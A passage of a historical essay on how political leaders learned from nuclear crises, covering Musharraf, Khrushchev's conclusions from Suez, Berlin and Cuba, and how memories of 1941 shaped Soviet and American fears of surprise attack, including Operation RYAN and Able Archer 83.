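American pressure is the strongest rival explanation in Musharraf's case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States pressed him to rein in the Kashmir insurgents, and Cohen admits that this coincided with the nuclear scare. He argues that Musharraf made few real concessions to Washington, handing over no militants to India and later releasing many of those he had arrested. But pressure that did not get everything it sought could still have played a part in the move to secret talks.

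Cohen does not separate the effect of fear from the effect of new information. Musharraf could hope that India would tolerate the insurgency until May 2002, when he saw India threaten to invade. That threat would have given even a calm president reason to change course. Showing that fear made the difference would require cases of leaders who received the same warning without being frightened, or who were frightened without learning anything new about their opponent.

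Fear is also hard to measure. Cohen relies on what leaders and people near them said, and for Pakistan he adds newspaper coverage. That coverage was about eight times heavier in the last week of May 2002 than after the attack on India's parliament in December 2001. Heavy coverage shows that the crisis alarmed journalists, but it is poor evidence of the president's state of mind. Another danger is inferring from a leader's continued risk-taking that he was not frightened enough.

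Few countries have ever had nuclear weapons, so nobody can collect hundreds of examples, as Horowitz and Stam could. Cohen's *When Proliferation Causes Peace* examines the Soviet Union and Pakistan in depth and the United States, China and India more briefly.

The lesson may also fade when the people who learned it leave office. Cohen expected successors to behave similarly, because many would have lived through the same crisis. But India and Pakistan exchanged air, missile and drone strikes in May 2025, after both Musharraf and Atal Bihari Vajpayee, India's prime minister in 2002, had died.

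### Caution or confidence?

What leaders learn from an event depends partly on how it ended. The small states Reiter studied kept policies that had worked and usually dropped those that had failed. Horowitz and Stam found that leaders who had been on the winning side in a war, as soldiers or rebels, were more likely to start wars in office.

Defeat did not have the opposite effect. Rebels who had lost started disputes in 36 per cent of the years studied, the highest raw rate of any group, although the difference was no longer reliable after adjustment. The effect of victory was inconsistent. In the tests on quiet countries and unexpected successors, leaders who had won a war were less likely to start disputes. Most of these disputes were much smaller than wars, so the results do not directly contradict the finding about wars, but they make any simple rule about winners hard to defend.

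A nuclear crisis that ends peacefully, like other near misses, can teach leaders caution or confidence. The leaders Cohen studied became more careful, perhaps because they remembered how close disaster had come and thought they had helped to cause it. A leader who remembered mainly that the other side had given way could become more confident in threats after the same crisis.

The same leader can also learn confidence in force at one time and caution at another. Mao won a civil war as a rebel, and Horowitz and Stam cite research suggesting that this success led him to expect force to work again. According to Cohen, Mao became more careful only after 1969, when he was 75 and had governed China for twenty years.

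## What did Khrushchev conclude from the Suez crisis?

Nikita Khrushchev faced two nuclear scares as Soviet leader, and the first appears to have made him more confident and the second more cautious. In November 1956 he hinted at a rocket attack on Britain and France, and about a day later they stopped fighting in Egypt. In October 1962 he had to agree to take his missiles out of Cuba. Historians know a good deal about why Britain and France stopped, so Suez is an unusually good case for comparing the lesson a leader drew with the lesson the event supported.

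### Five messages from Moscow

Khrushchev was handling two crises at once. Hungarians had risen against their Soviet-backed government in late October, and within days Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, which had been buying Soviet arms. Blum (1976), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Strategic Deterrence*, reconstructed what followed almost hour by hour:

- 2 November: The UN General Assembly passed an American resolution calling for a ceasefire. Egypt accepted at once.
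- 4 November: Soviet troops attacked Budapest to end the revolt. The General Assembly approved a UN force to stand between Egypt and Israel.
- 5 November: British and French paratroops landed at Port Said, at the northern end of the canal. Late that afternoon, London time, the Soviet government sent messages to the UN Security Council and to Eisenhower. At ten in the evening it broadcast three more, to Britain, France and Israel.
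- 6 November: The main British and French force landed from the sea in the early morning, as planned. At 9.45 Eden decided to stop. The ceasefire took effect at midnight.

Nikolai Bulganin, the head of the Soviet government, signed the letters, but Khrushchev had dictated them. *Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower, Sir Anthony Eden, M. Mollet* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1956) reprints them. The letter to Eden asked where Britain would have been if a stronger country had attacked it by "other means, such as rocket techniques". It also said the Soviet government was "fully determined to crush the aggressors". The letter to Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, referred to "modern and terrible means of destruction" but did not mention rockets.

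Neither letter set a deadline or stated what would happen if the fighting went on. Blum noticed that the five messages were most explicit about the mildest threat, military action through the UN, and vaguest about rocket attack. Eden could have read the passage about rockets as a warning of war or as a debating point about bombing a weaker country.

### What could Soviet forces do?

The Soviet Union could do little with rockets during the crisis. It had tested its first nuclear-armed missile, the R-5M, only in February 1956. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1956) of 6 November credited the Soviets with a missile that could reach Britain from Eastern Europe. According to the New York Sun's *Nikita Khrushchev's Hard Bargains*, a review of a history by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, the missiles that might have hit London or Paris were not yet on combat duty.

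*A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* (Maloney, 2026) is a study of both superpowers' nuclear forces during the crisis. Maloney counts at least 1,300 older Soviet Tu-4 bombers and 300 Tu-16 jets, not all of them fitted for nuclear weapons. American intelligence did not know that a division of Tu-16s in Ukraine was already standing by with nuclear bombs.

Khrushchev could have carried out a nuclear attack on Britain or France, but he could not have protected his own country from American retaliation. In *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass*, a late-1990s article in American Heritage, his son Sergei, who became a missile engineer, writes that the Soviet Union had 426 nuclear warheads in 1956 and the United States had more than ten times as many. Khrushchev was bluffing about his rockets, and almost certainly about his willingness to attack at all.

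Khrushchev had little to offer Egypt either. The Syrian president, Shukri al-Kuwatly, was in Moscow and begged for Soviet intervention. According to an Egyptian editor close to Nasser, whom Blum quotes, the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, unfolded a map and asked al-Kuwatly how the Soviets could intervene. Most of Egypt's new Soviet-built jet bombers had Soviet or East European crews, who flew many of the planes to Syria and Saudi Arabia instead of fighting.

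The CIA thought an all-out Soviet attack on Britain or France highly unlikely, and suspected that the Soviet leaders wanted credit for whatever settlement the UN imposed. Eisenhower was less sure. He told his advisers that the Soviets were "scared and furious", and compared their state of mind to Hitler's in his last days. He approved every precaution his military chiefs proposed except sending the Strategic Air Command's refuelling aircraft to their forward bases. Maloney infers from this refusal that Eisenhower was holding his bombers in reserve as a signal.

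### Who stopped the fighting?

Most historians give the United States the main credit for ending the invasion. A run on sterling had left Britain needing a loan from the International Monetary Fund, and the Eisenhower administration withheld its support until London agreed to leave Egypt. The administration had also opposed its allies at the UN. Eden was ill and under pressure from his Cabinet, and once he gave way the French could not continue alone.

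Eden's official reason for landing troops had also disappeared. Britain and France claimed to be separating the Israelis from the Egyptians, but by the evening of 5 November the two sides had stopped fighting. Eden used this in his reply to Bulganin, telling him that the operation had now virtually achieved its aim.

The Soviet letters did not stop the seaborne landing, which went ahead a few hours after the broadcast. Maloney cites CIA officer Chester Cooper's recollection that the British and French were relaxed at a briefing where the agency dismissed the missile threat. After the ceasefire, the pressure again came from Eisenhower. In *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden*, he urged Eden on 6 November to accept the UN's terms "without condition". The next day he made clear that a meeting Eden wanted would have to wait until British and French troops were leaving.

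At first, some people outside the Kremlin also credited the Soviet threats with bringing about the quick ceasefire. On 7 November the CIA bulletin explained it as "a sharp turn toward caution" after the Soviet notes arrived. Its analysts were writing within hours of the event, but they had far better access to Western governments than Khrushchev did.

The notes may also have had some effect through Washington. Eisenhower wanted to keep the great powers out of the UN force so that the Soviets would have no excuse to join it, and he did not want Egypt to start bargaining with Soviet support. The threats gave him one more reason to hurry Eden. They probably contributed a little to the timing of the ceasefire, but much less than Khrushchev later claimed.

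### What Khrushchev believed

Sergei Khrushchev, who was 21 at the time, described the letter as an ultimatum to stop the war within 24 hours. In his account, it prompted Eden, in his pyjamas, to telephone Mollet. "One way or another, the warning worked," he wrote. From then on his father reacted just as sharply to every crisis near the Soviet Union. Cohen also quotes Sergei as recalling that his father learned that "the mere mention of nuclear-armed missiles had a powerful effect".

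This is a poor history of the ceasefire. The letter contained no 24-hour deadline, and Sergei attributes the story about the pyjamas to the Cambridge spy ring, whose best-known members had lost their government posts by then. But an inaccurate family story can still be good evidence of what the man who told it believed. According to the New York Sun, Fursenko and Naftali, who used minutes of the Presidium, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, also found that Khrushchev was convinced his bluff had succeeded and never understood why Britain and France had stopped.

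Blum suggests, more cynically, that the Soviet leaders may have sent their threats just before a ceasefire they already expected, so that the Arab world would thank them for it. By 5 November they could see that the Americans were pressing their allies hard. In that case Khrushchev would have known that his letters had not caused the ceasefire, although Blum leaves open whether the timing was skill or luck. Even so, he could have learned from the reaction that others took Soviet rockets seriously enough for him to bluff again.

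### How far should Suez have changed his mind?

A made-up example can show how large the error might have been. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody measured Khrushchev's beliefs.

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that nuclear threats work. He then makes a threat, and the other side withdraws. Withdrawal was 90 per cent likely if threats work, and still 80 per cent likely if they do not, because the other side's main ally was demanding it. In 100 such situations, threats would work in 20, and 18 of these would end in withdrawal. Threats would not work in the other 80, but 64 of these would end in withdrawal anyway. Of the 82 withdrawals, 18 come from situations where threats work, so his estimate should rise from 20 to about 22 per cent.

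Now suppose he ignores the ally and thinks the chance of withdrawal without an effective threat was only 10 per cent. He then counts 8 withdrawals where he should have counted 64, and his belief becomes 18 out of 26, or about 69 per cent.

| Chance of withdrawal if threats do not work | Belief that threats work, after the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| 80% | 22% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 69% |

This provides a benchmark for overlearning. The event warranted an increase of 2 percentage points, but the second leader made an increase of 49. He reasoned correctly from his numbers, but one of them was badly wrong.

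The middle row uses an estimate that a leader could reasonably have made at the time. Because much of the American pressure on Britain was private, someone in Moscow might have put the chance of withdrawal without Soviet threats at 50 per cent. That estimate would have led him to 31 per cent, which is too high but understandable. Khrushchev had less excuse for going well above that, because the American opposition at the UN was public. But on 31 October he had told the world that the United States was in league with Britain and France, and if he believed that, he would have had trouble recognising American pressure on them.

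### Did the crisis end in the Arctic?

Maloney argues that the nuclear side of the crisis lasted until early December, weeks after most accounts end it. On 17 November the Soviet Union exploded a 900-kiloton bomb and, unusually, announced it. Two or three days later, more than 20 bombers flew from Moscow into the Arctic and stopped reporting their positions once past the 80th parallel. Soviet soldiers then began delaying Western military trains to and from Berlin. On 29 November the United States sent 72 B-47 bombers north in Operation Road Block. About half carried nuclear weapons, but nearly all of those weapons lacked the cores needed for a nuclear explosion. American intelligence reported no further Soviet bomber demonstrations that December or January.

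Maloney believes that each side was signalling to the other and that the Soviets backed off when the Americans showed greater strength. He had to infer much of this. He found no document that connects Eisenhower directly to Road Block, and neither Khrushchev's memoirs nor his son's mention it. The US Air Force asked on 8 November for permission to cross Canada at the end of the month, so Road Block cannot have begun as an answer to the Soviet flights of 19 and 20 November, though it may have been an answer to the letters of the 5th. Inferring that the operation worked because quiet followed it is also much like Khrushchev's reasoning about his letters.

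If Maloney is right, Khrushchev saw within a month of his apparent success that the Americans would answer a nuclear demonstration with a bigger one. That was a reason for caution, but he does not seem to have heeded it. Maloney agrees with other historians on the main point, that the British and French withdrew because of American displeasure and would have left even without the rocket threat.

### From Berlin to Cuba

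Over the next six years Khrushchev practised brinkmanship, deliberately raising the risk of war to seek concessions. His main target was West Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied although it lay deep inside East Germany. In November 1958 he announced that he would end the agreements that gave them access to the city, and allowed six months for a settlement, but the Western powers stayed. The New York Sun reports that Anastas Mikoyan, a senior colleague, led opposition to the policy in the Presidium.

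Khrushchev also boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". His son Sergei asked how he could claim this when the country had no more than half a dozen intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev laughed and said the number did not matter as long as the Americans believed it was enough.

Khrushchev tried again in June 1961, when he met Kennedy in Vienna. He threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western access to Berlin, and to respond with military force if the Americans tried to use the access routes afterwards. He later set a deadline of 31 December. Kennedy knew from intelligence reports that the Soviet Union was far behind in nuclear weapons. He called up reserves and asked Congress for much more money for defence. In August the East Germans began building the Berlin Wall to stop their citizens leaving, and in October Khrushchev extended the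 deadline.

Two failed threats should have weakened Khrushchev's confidence. The illustrative leader came out of his first crisis 69 per cent confident that threats generally work. If a threat fails 40 per cent of the time when that belief is true and 90 per cent of the time when it is false, one failure would lower his confidence to 50 per cent and a second to 31, still above the 20 he started with. A leader who had judged the first crisis correctly would be at about 5. An early mistake of this size can therefore persist despite a good deal of contrary evidence, even when the person who made it treats that evidence fairly.

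Khrushchev did not judge the outcome of his Berlin ultimatum fairly. After October 1961 he insisted that its purpose had been to get the Berlin Wall, which let him present a failure as a success. In January 1962 he told the Presidium to keep up the pressure on the West, comparing it to liquid that bulges above the rim of a glass without spilling. Without that pressure, he said, "we let the enemy live peacefully".

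That year he sent missiles to Cuba. He planned to install 40, twice the number that could then reach the United States from Soviet territory. The New York Sun presents this mainly as another attempt to force a settlement in Berlin, and quotes his forecast about Kennedy: "Of course, he will not want war. He will concede." Sergei says his father wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion. Both motives are plausible, and either way the plan depended on the Americans giving way to a nuclear threat, as Khrushchev thought the British and French had done in 1956.

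Neither Sergei nor the review quotes Khrushchev citing Suez when he planned these later moves. The case for a connection is that he believed the first threat had worked and repeatedly used the same method.

### Would he have bluffed anyway?

Khrushchev was already boasting about his missiles before Suez. Sergei reports that on a visit to Britain in April 1956, Khrushchev asked his hosts whether they knew how many nuclear warheads it would take to wipe out their island. When nobody answered, he offered to tell them, and cheerfully added that he had plenty of warheads and the missiles to deliver them. In his memoirs, Khrushchev also describes telling British ministers about his rockets, though elsewhere in the book he denies that he meant to threaten anyone.

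Sergei says his father bluffed because he was weak and afraid of an American attack. Khrushchev wanted to spend money on housing and farming, and bluffing was a cheap substitute for weapons. When the navy asked for about 130 billion roubles over ten years, Khrushchev asked its commander whether he could beat the Americans if he had all those ships today. The admiral said no, and Khrushchev stopped building a large surface fleet. He therefore had reason to exaggerate his strength regardless of what happened at Suez.

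This explains the boasts, which were meant to deter an attack, better than it explains the ultimatums over Berlin. A weak country that fears attack has good reason to look strong, but also to avoid provoking a stronger one. Khrushchev must have thought the United States might give way when he demanded that it give up its position in Berlin, and Suez was his best evidence for that. Most likely his country's weakness gave him the motive to bluff, and Suez made him too confident about what bluffing could achieve.

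### What October 1962 changed

After Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, Khrushchev began to talk about fear. "We started out and then got afraid," he told the Presidium, as quoted by Cohen. On 30 October, two days after he agreed to withdraw the missiles, he told the Czechoslovak leader that they had been "truly on the verge of war". In December he admitted to a visitor that he had been scared and that "it would have been insane not to have been scared". He said he was glad if his fright had helped prevent a war. This last remark flattered him by presenting his retreat as wise, but what he told his colleagues in private also suggests that he was afraid.

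His conduct changed too. He withdrew the threat of a new ultimatum over Berlin and did not try to put missiles back in Cuba. In August 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Cohen attributes the change to fear, in line with his general theory of nuclear crises. Fursenko and Naftali, as the New York Sun reports them, put more weight on Khrushchev's recognition that pressure would not work. But Khrushchev kept up the pressure over Berlin even after his threats failed there. Cohen finds that he did not fear imminent nuclear war in those crises. This suggests that failure alone was not enough to change his approach, although his retreat from Cuba was also a much clearer failure than Berlin, which may explain the difference.

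Sergei's account offers a third explanation. By 1963 the Soviet Union had several dozen intercontinental missiles in place. Even if the overall balance had hardly changed, as Cohen argues, his father thought these missiles were enough to deter an attack. If Khrushchev had bluffed because he was weak, he now had less need to.

In an undergraduate thesis, *Back from the Brink*, Weil (2011) compared learning with other explanations, including the nuclear balance, the quarrel with China and Soviet domestic politics. He concluded that leaders are most likely to change their beliefs after a formative event, in this case the Cuban missile crisis. He also noted that Khrushchev's conduct was never simply aggressive. Even during the Berlin crisis that began in 1958, Soviet negotiators were accommodating in talks on a test ban, so the 1963 treaty was not a complete reversal.

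Khrushchev did not give up nuclear threats altogether. In March 1963 a Soviet marshal asked him for more small nuclear weapons for the battlefield. He refused, partly because he thought they would make nuclear war easier to start. According to his son Sergei, he preferred very large bombs, which were more convenient "not to use but to threaten with".

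## How did 1941 shape the superpowers' fear of surprise attack?

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a plan to let each side photograph the other's territory from the air so that neither could secretly prepare a surprise attack. Khrushchev refused. According to his son Sergei in American Heritage, he feared that the flights would reveal how weak the Soviet Union was and tempt the Americans to strike first. Both men led countries that had suffered a surprise attack in 1941.

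### Two attacks

Germany invaded the Soviet Union at dawn on 22 June 1941, in an operation code-named Barbarossa. *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of a US Army history, describes German troops capturing Soviet soldiers in their barracks. The Germans had taken every bridge on the border rivers from the Baltic to the Carpathians before Moscow issued its first order to counterattack. By the end of the year, the Red Army had lost more than three million men killed, captured or missing. About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war.

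Stalin had plenty of warning. Fischer's monograph for the CIA, *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), cites a study listing more than 80 indications of the coming attack. Stalin assumed that Hitler would not fight on two fronts or attack without first issuing an ultimatum. German counter-intelligence encouraged him by passing off the build-up in Poland as preparation for an invasion of Britain.

On 7 December, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. In about two hours they killed some 2,400 Americans, hit all eight battleships in port and destroyed nearly 200 aircraft. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and Washington expected war, but mainly in South-East Asia.

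Most of the people who governed the United States and the Soviet Union during the next forty years were adults in 1941, so on Jervis's account Pearl Harbor and the German invasion should have strongly influenced them. Many Americans concluded that their government had the right information before Pearl Harbor but failed to put it together. The Soviet Union took longer to reach an official conclusion because Stalin, who had misjudged the German threat, stayed in power until 1953.

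### Pearl Harbor in American planning

Congress investigated the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1945 and 1946, recommended closer integration of army and navy intelligence, and created the CIA in 1947. Truman wrote in his memoirs that better coordination of information would have made the attack much harder, perhaps impossible. But officials who wanted a central agency because of the growing rivalry with Moscow also found Pearl Harbor a convenient argument, so the CIA's creation is poor evidence of how much the memory of the attack mattered.

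Nuclear weapons soon made surprise attack more dangerous. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, notes that American officials, in a policy paper of April 1950, expected the Soviet Union to be capable of a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years. In 1954 Eisenhower asked a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study the danger. In its report of February 1955, *Meeting the Threat of Surprise Attack*, the panel recommended faster work on missiles, better radar warning and better intelligence. Members of the panel had already persuaded Eisenhower to build the U-2 spy plane.

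After the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, Eisenhower defended the flights by telling reporters, "No one wants another Pearl Harbor." The remark fits the request he made to Killian's panel six years earlier, but he was making excuses for an embarrassing failure, so it does not show on its own why he had approved the plane.

If Pearl Harbor did help to produce the U-2, that lesson helped Eisenhower judge Soviet strength. In 1955 air force intelligence predicted that the Soviets would soon have far more bombers than the United States, and after the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957 many Americans feared a "missile gap" too. Eisenhower was sceptical, partly because the U-2's photographs, though incomplete, showed no rapidly growing Soviet missile force. Holloway reports that by 1962 the United States had 203 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 36.

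A committee named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, was more alarmed. In November 1957 it warned that a surprise attack could destroy the American bomber force on the ground. It recommended spreading the bombers out, keeping more of them ready to fly, building many more missiles and spending about $25 billion on fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected the shelter programme and much of the other spending. But the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, had already begun keeping some of them ready to take off within 15 minutes. By 1960 about a third of the force was on this level of alert. During the 1960s the command also kept a few nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. It ended these flights in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered radioactive material.

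Planners could recognize the vulnerability of parked bombers without remembering Pearl Harbor. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, identified it by comparing distances, warning times and the cost of different bases.

### Signals and noise

His wife, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, also worked at RAND and wrote the most influential study of the attack, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals, or evidence pointing to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or contradictory information around it. She thought American officials had enough relevant evidence before 7 December but too much irrelevant material along with it. They had evidence that Japan might attack Malaya, the Philippines or Soviet Siberia, and the signs pointing to Hawaii stood out only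 afterwards.

Expectations mattered too. On 27 November Washington warned the army commander in Hawaii, General Walter Short, that war might come at any moment. Short feared sabotage by local residents, so he had his aircraft parked close together, where guards could watch them. This made the aircraft easier for the Japanese to destroy.

Wohlstetter concluded that no reform could guarantee a clear warning, and that the United States should therefore build defences that would work without one. Her husband and other RAND analysts were recommending much the same for the bomber force. Her colleagues therefore already had a use for this lesson, though that does not make her history wrong.

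The historian David Kahn later argued that the Americans had too few signals, since no message they had decoded before the attack mentioned a raid on Pearl Harbor. The two explanations are partly compatible, because Washington had many signs that war was coming but very few of where it would start. However, Kahn's account suggests collecting more intelligence, while Wohlstetter's suggests that collecting more may make the important items harder to find.

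### The Soviet Union reconsiders 1941

Under Stalin, Soviet military doctrine held that lasting factors such as morale and reserves decided wars, and that surprise brought only a temporary advantage. This made Stalin's mistake in 1941 look less serious. After his death, officers began to discuss surprise more openly. In 1955 Marshal Pavel Rotmistrov argued in the General Staff's journal that a surprise nuclear attack could decide a war, and that Soviet forces must be ready to strike first if they saw one coming.

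Soviet writers were revising the history of 1941 at the same time. *Current Intelligence Staff Study*, a CIA paper, found that in 1955 they began to describe the opening months of the war as a defeat, which earlier accounts had called a prelude to victory. In his secret speech of February 1956, Khrushchev blamed Stalin personally for leaving the country unprepared. By 1962, Soviet military writers disagreed about much, including how long a nuclear war would last, but none disputed that it would probably begin with a surprise attack (CIA, 1962).

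The timing suggests that 1941 shaped the fear of surprise attack and that this fear also shaped how Soviet officers studied 1941. The facts were the same fourteen years later, but nuclear weapons had given the officers a new reason to study them, and Stalin's death had made it safer to say what they found.

Holloway writes that by 1960 each superpower thought it essential to be able to pre-empt, or strike an enemy who was about to attack. A false warning of an attack could therefore, in principle, have started a war.

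### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", especially preparations for a nuclear strike. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was in the room. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, found the speech in Ukrainian KGB files. The programme that followed was called Operation RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack.

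In February 1983 Moscow sent KGB stations in the West detailed instructions to find out where governments would move their leaders in wartime, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), describes other signs the planners wanted to watch for, including full car parks at government buildings and museums closing to evacuate their collections. They did not settle on a final list of 292 signs until 1986.

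Nearly all of these signs also have innocent causes, a problem Roberta Wohlstetter would have recognised. If each of the 292 turned up by chance on one day in a hundred, about three would appear on an ordinary day. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for the British, said that stations had to pass on alarming information even when they did not believe it. Such reports partly reflected Moscow's own fears, so officials there who took them as independent evidence were mistaken.

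Fischer thinks memories of 1941 shaped RYAN's methods. Stalin had chosen the most comforting interpretation of his intelligence, so RYAN's designers told officers to assume the worst. Stalin had also distrusted secret agents and preferred indirect signs that an enemy could not easily fake. One of his intelligence chiefs supposedly tracked the price of mutton in occupied Europe, expecting it to fall when the Germans slaughtered sheep to make winter coats. But Hitler planned to win before winter and ordered no coats. In the 1980s Moscow told its London station to look for similar indirect signs, including changes in the price of blood, which British donors give free, and mass slaughter of cattle.

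This parallel is attractive but open to doubt. Fischer takes the mutton story from the defector Viktor Suvorov, and most historians reject Suvorov's main claim, that Stalin was himself about to attack Germany. Blood banks and food stocks are also fairly obvious things to watch for anyone expecting a war.

The Soviet leaders also had recent reasons to worry. The KGB concluded in an early 1981 assessment that the world balance was turning against them, and American ships and aircraft were testing Soviet defences close to the border. NATO planned to put new Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983. Andropov, who had by then succeeded Brezhnev, told a West German politician that these could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for missiles launched from America.

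### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the steps for releasing nuclear weapons. Gordievsky later said that Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram around 8 or 9 November, wrongly reporting an alert at American bases, and that the KGB thought the countdown to war might have begun. Historians still disagree about whether the episode was a near miss.

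The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board made the strongest official case that the 1983 war scare was real, in a February 1990 report based on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarises the evidence. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them, and stopped all other military flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

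The board also criticised two American intelligence estimates from 1984, in which analysts confidently dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. It thought the analysts should have set out several explanations and compared the risk of being wrong about each, which is sound advice whatever the Soviets really believed.

During the exercise, General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned that Soviet aircraft in East Germany were on alert and advised against raising the American alert level. The board praised this decision but considered it lucky. In a memorandum reprinted in *Editorial Note*, an appendix to the State Department's published records, Perroots wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known then what he learned later.

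Miles argues that Soviet leaders never took the exercise for a real attack. He relies on East German and Czechoslovak archives and on interviews with Soviet officers, and makes four main points:

- East German intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance and told its government that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation.
- Soviet officers were monitoring NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a genuine order to fire.
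- The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed domestic matters at its next meeting, on 15 November.
- The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons.

The last point would be nearly decisive if the date were certain, but the board reported that Soviet aircraft were grounded until the 10th. The Politburo's agenda is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Andropov was gravely ill and ran the country largely from his hospital bed. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits to the hospital.

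Miles also describes RYAN in 1983 as a research project that nobody would have trusted with a decision about war. This is convincing for the computer system that was meant to weigh the signs, but it understates the rest of RYAN. In October 1983, a senior KGB official told the East Germans that some officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks.

Some Soviet documents show concern about NATO exercises. On 19 November Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, wrote in *Pravda* that the exercises were becoming hard to tell from preparations for a real attack. He may have been writing propaganda, but the National Security Archive also found the warning in a confidential military journal, which was not meant for foreign readers. Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his units went on combat alert. He said they knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not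 completely rule out a strike, and that they never came close to launching.

Miles makes the stronger case, that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack that week. Even the National Security Archive, which argues that the war scare was real, finds no evidence that Soviet leaders were about to launch one. The board was right that Soviet forces behaved unusually, but most of its evidence came from Western intelligence, which could observe aircraft much more easily than it could judge motives. The Soviets' general fear that war might begin under cover of an exercise is much better documented than a panic in November.

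### What did the memories add?

A Soviet leader could fear a nuclear attack without having lived through 1941. In one exercise, Soviet generals told Brezhnev that an American strike would kill 80 million of his citizens, then asked him to press a button to launch a missile. He trembled and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" The story comes from a general who was there and appears in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a strike would mean 80,000 expected deaths, which is reason enough to look for warning signs.

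Soviet officials referred to 1941 among themselves. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, told the diplomat Anatoly Dobrynin in private that Soviet military doctrine came down to "1941 shall not be repeated". Because the remark was private, it is better evidence than a speech. But Akhromeyev later said that he had felt no immediate threat of war in 1983, which suggests that he could remember the invasion vividly without expecting another one that autumn.

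Another private reference to 1941 looks more like advocacy. In 1991 the deputy chief of KGB foreign intelligence warned the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, of an American plot to break up the Soviet Union, and reminded him that Stalin had rejected accurate warnings in 1941. Gorbachev was not facing a surprise attack, but the story was useful to an intelligence officer because the spies had been right and the leader had ignored them. Fischer replies that officials would not have used the theme this way unless they expected it to influence their superiors.

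First-hand memory of the invasion may not have been the main cause of the fear, because some people who lived through it did not share the fear. Dobrynin thought that Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he served who believed an attack might come at any moment, though Khrushchev and Brezhnev had both served in the war. Fischer suggests that older men felt the danger more than younger KGB officers such as Gordievsky, who doubted it. But Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, was 18 and living in Moscow when the Germans invaded, and he called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". Andropov's fifteen years as head of the KGB may explain his suspicion just as well as his memories do.

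Andropov was also inconsistent. In July 1981, two months after he told his officers to watch for a nuclear strike, he told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. "They are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them," he said, but added that he might be wrong. His remarks suggest that he was guarding against an unlikely disaster more than that he saw American leaders as another Hitler.

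Britain is a rough comparison, since it was well within range of Soviet bombers and had at least as much reason as the United States to fear a surprise attack. But the British remembered 1939 to 1941 as a time when they stood almost alone against Germany, and Holloway names the wish not to repeat that as one reason they wanted their own bomb. Countries facing similar weapons worried about different things, partly because their experiences of the war had differed.

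The main effect of the memory of 1941 may have been that Soviet officials tried harder to avoid missing an attack than to avoid a false alarm. Stalin had ignored a true warning, and his successors built a system to make sure they never missed one. In the nuclear age, a false alarm could have been as deadly as a missed attack. In 1941, a false alarm would probably have done far less harm, although Stalin feared that preparing too openly would provoke Hitler.

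Soviet officers sometimes remembered this. On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a new satellite system signalled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided it was a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once.

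## What lessons did the secret missile trade distort?

The Cuban missile crisis ended in a bargain that the American and Soviet governments hid, so for years most people who tried to learn from the crisis did not know how Kennedy had settled it. People who drew lessons from the German and Japanese attacks of 1941 at least agreed on the main event, because everyone knew that both countries had attacked without warning.

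### The evening of 27 October

The bargain concerned fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey. They took hours to fire, and a sniper's bullet could disable one. Some of Kennedy's aides later wrote that he had ordered the missiles removed before the crisis and was dismayed to find them still there. Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, used newly declassified records to show that Kennedy's own administration had installed them, probably because cancelling the deployment after the tense Vienna summit might have looked weak. In August 1962 Kennedy asked what could be done to remove the missiles, but Bernstein found no order to remove them.

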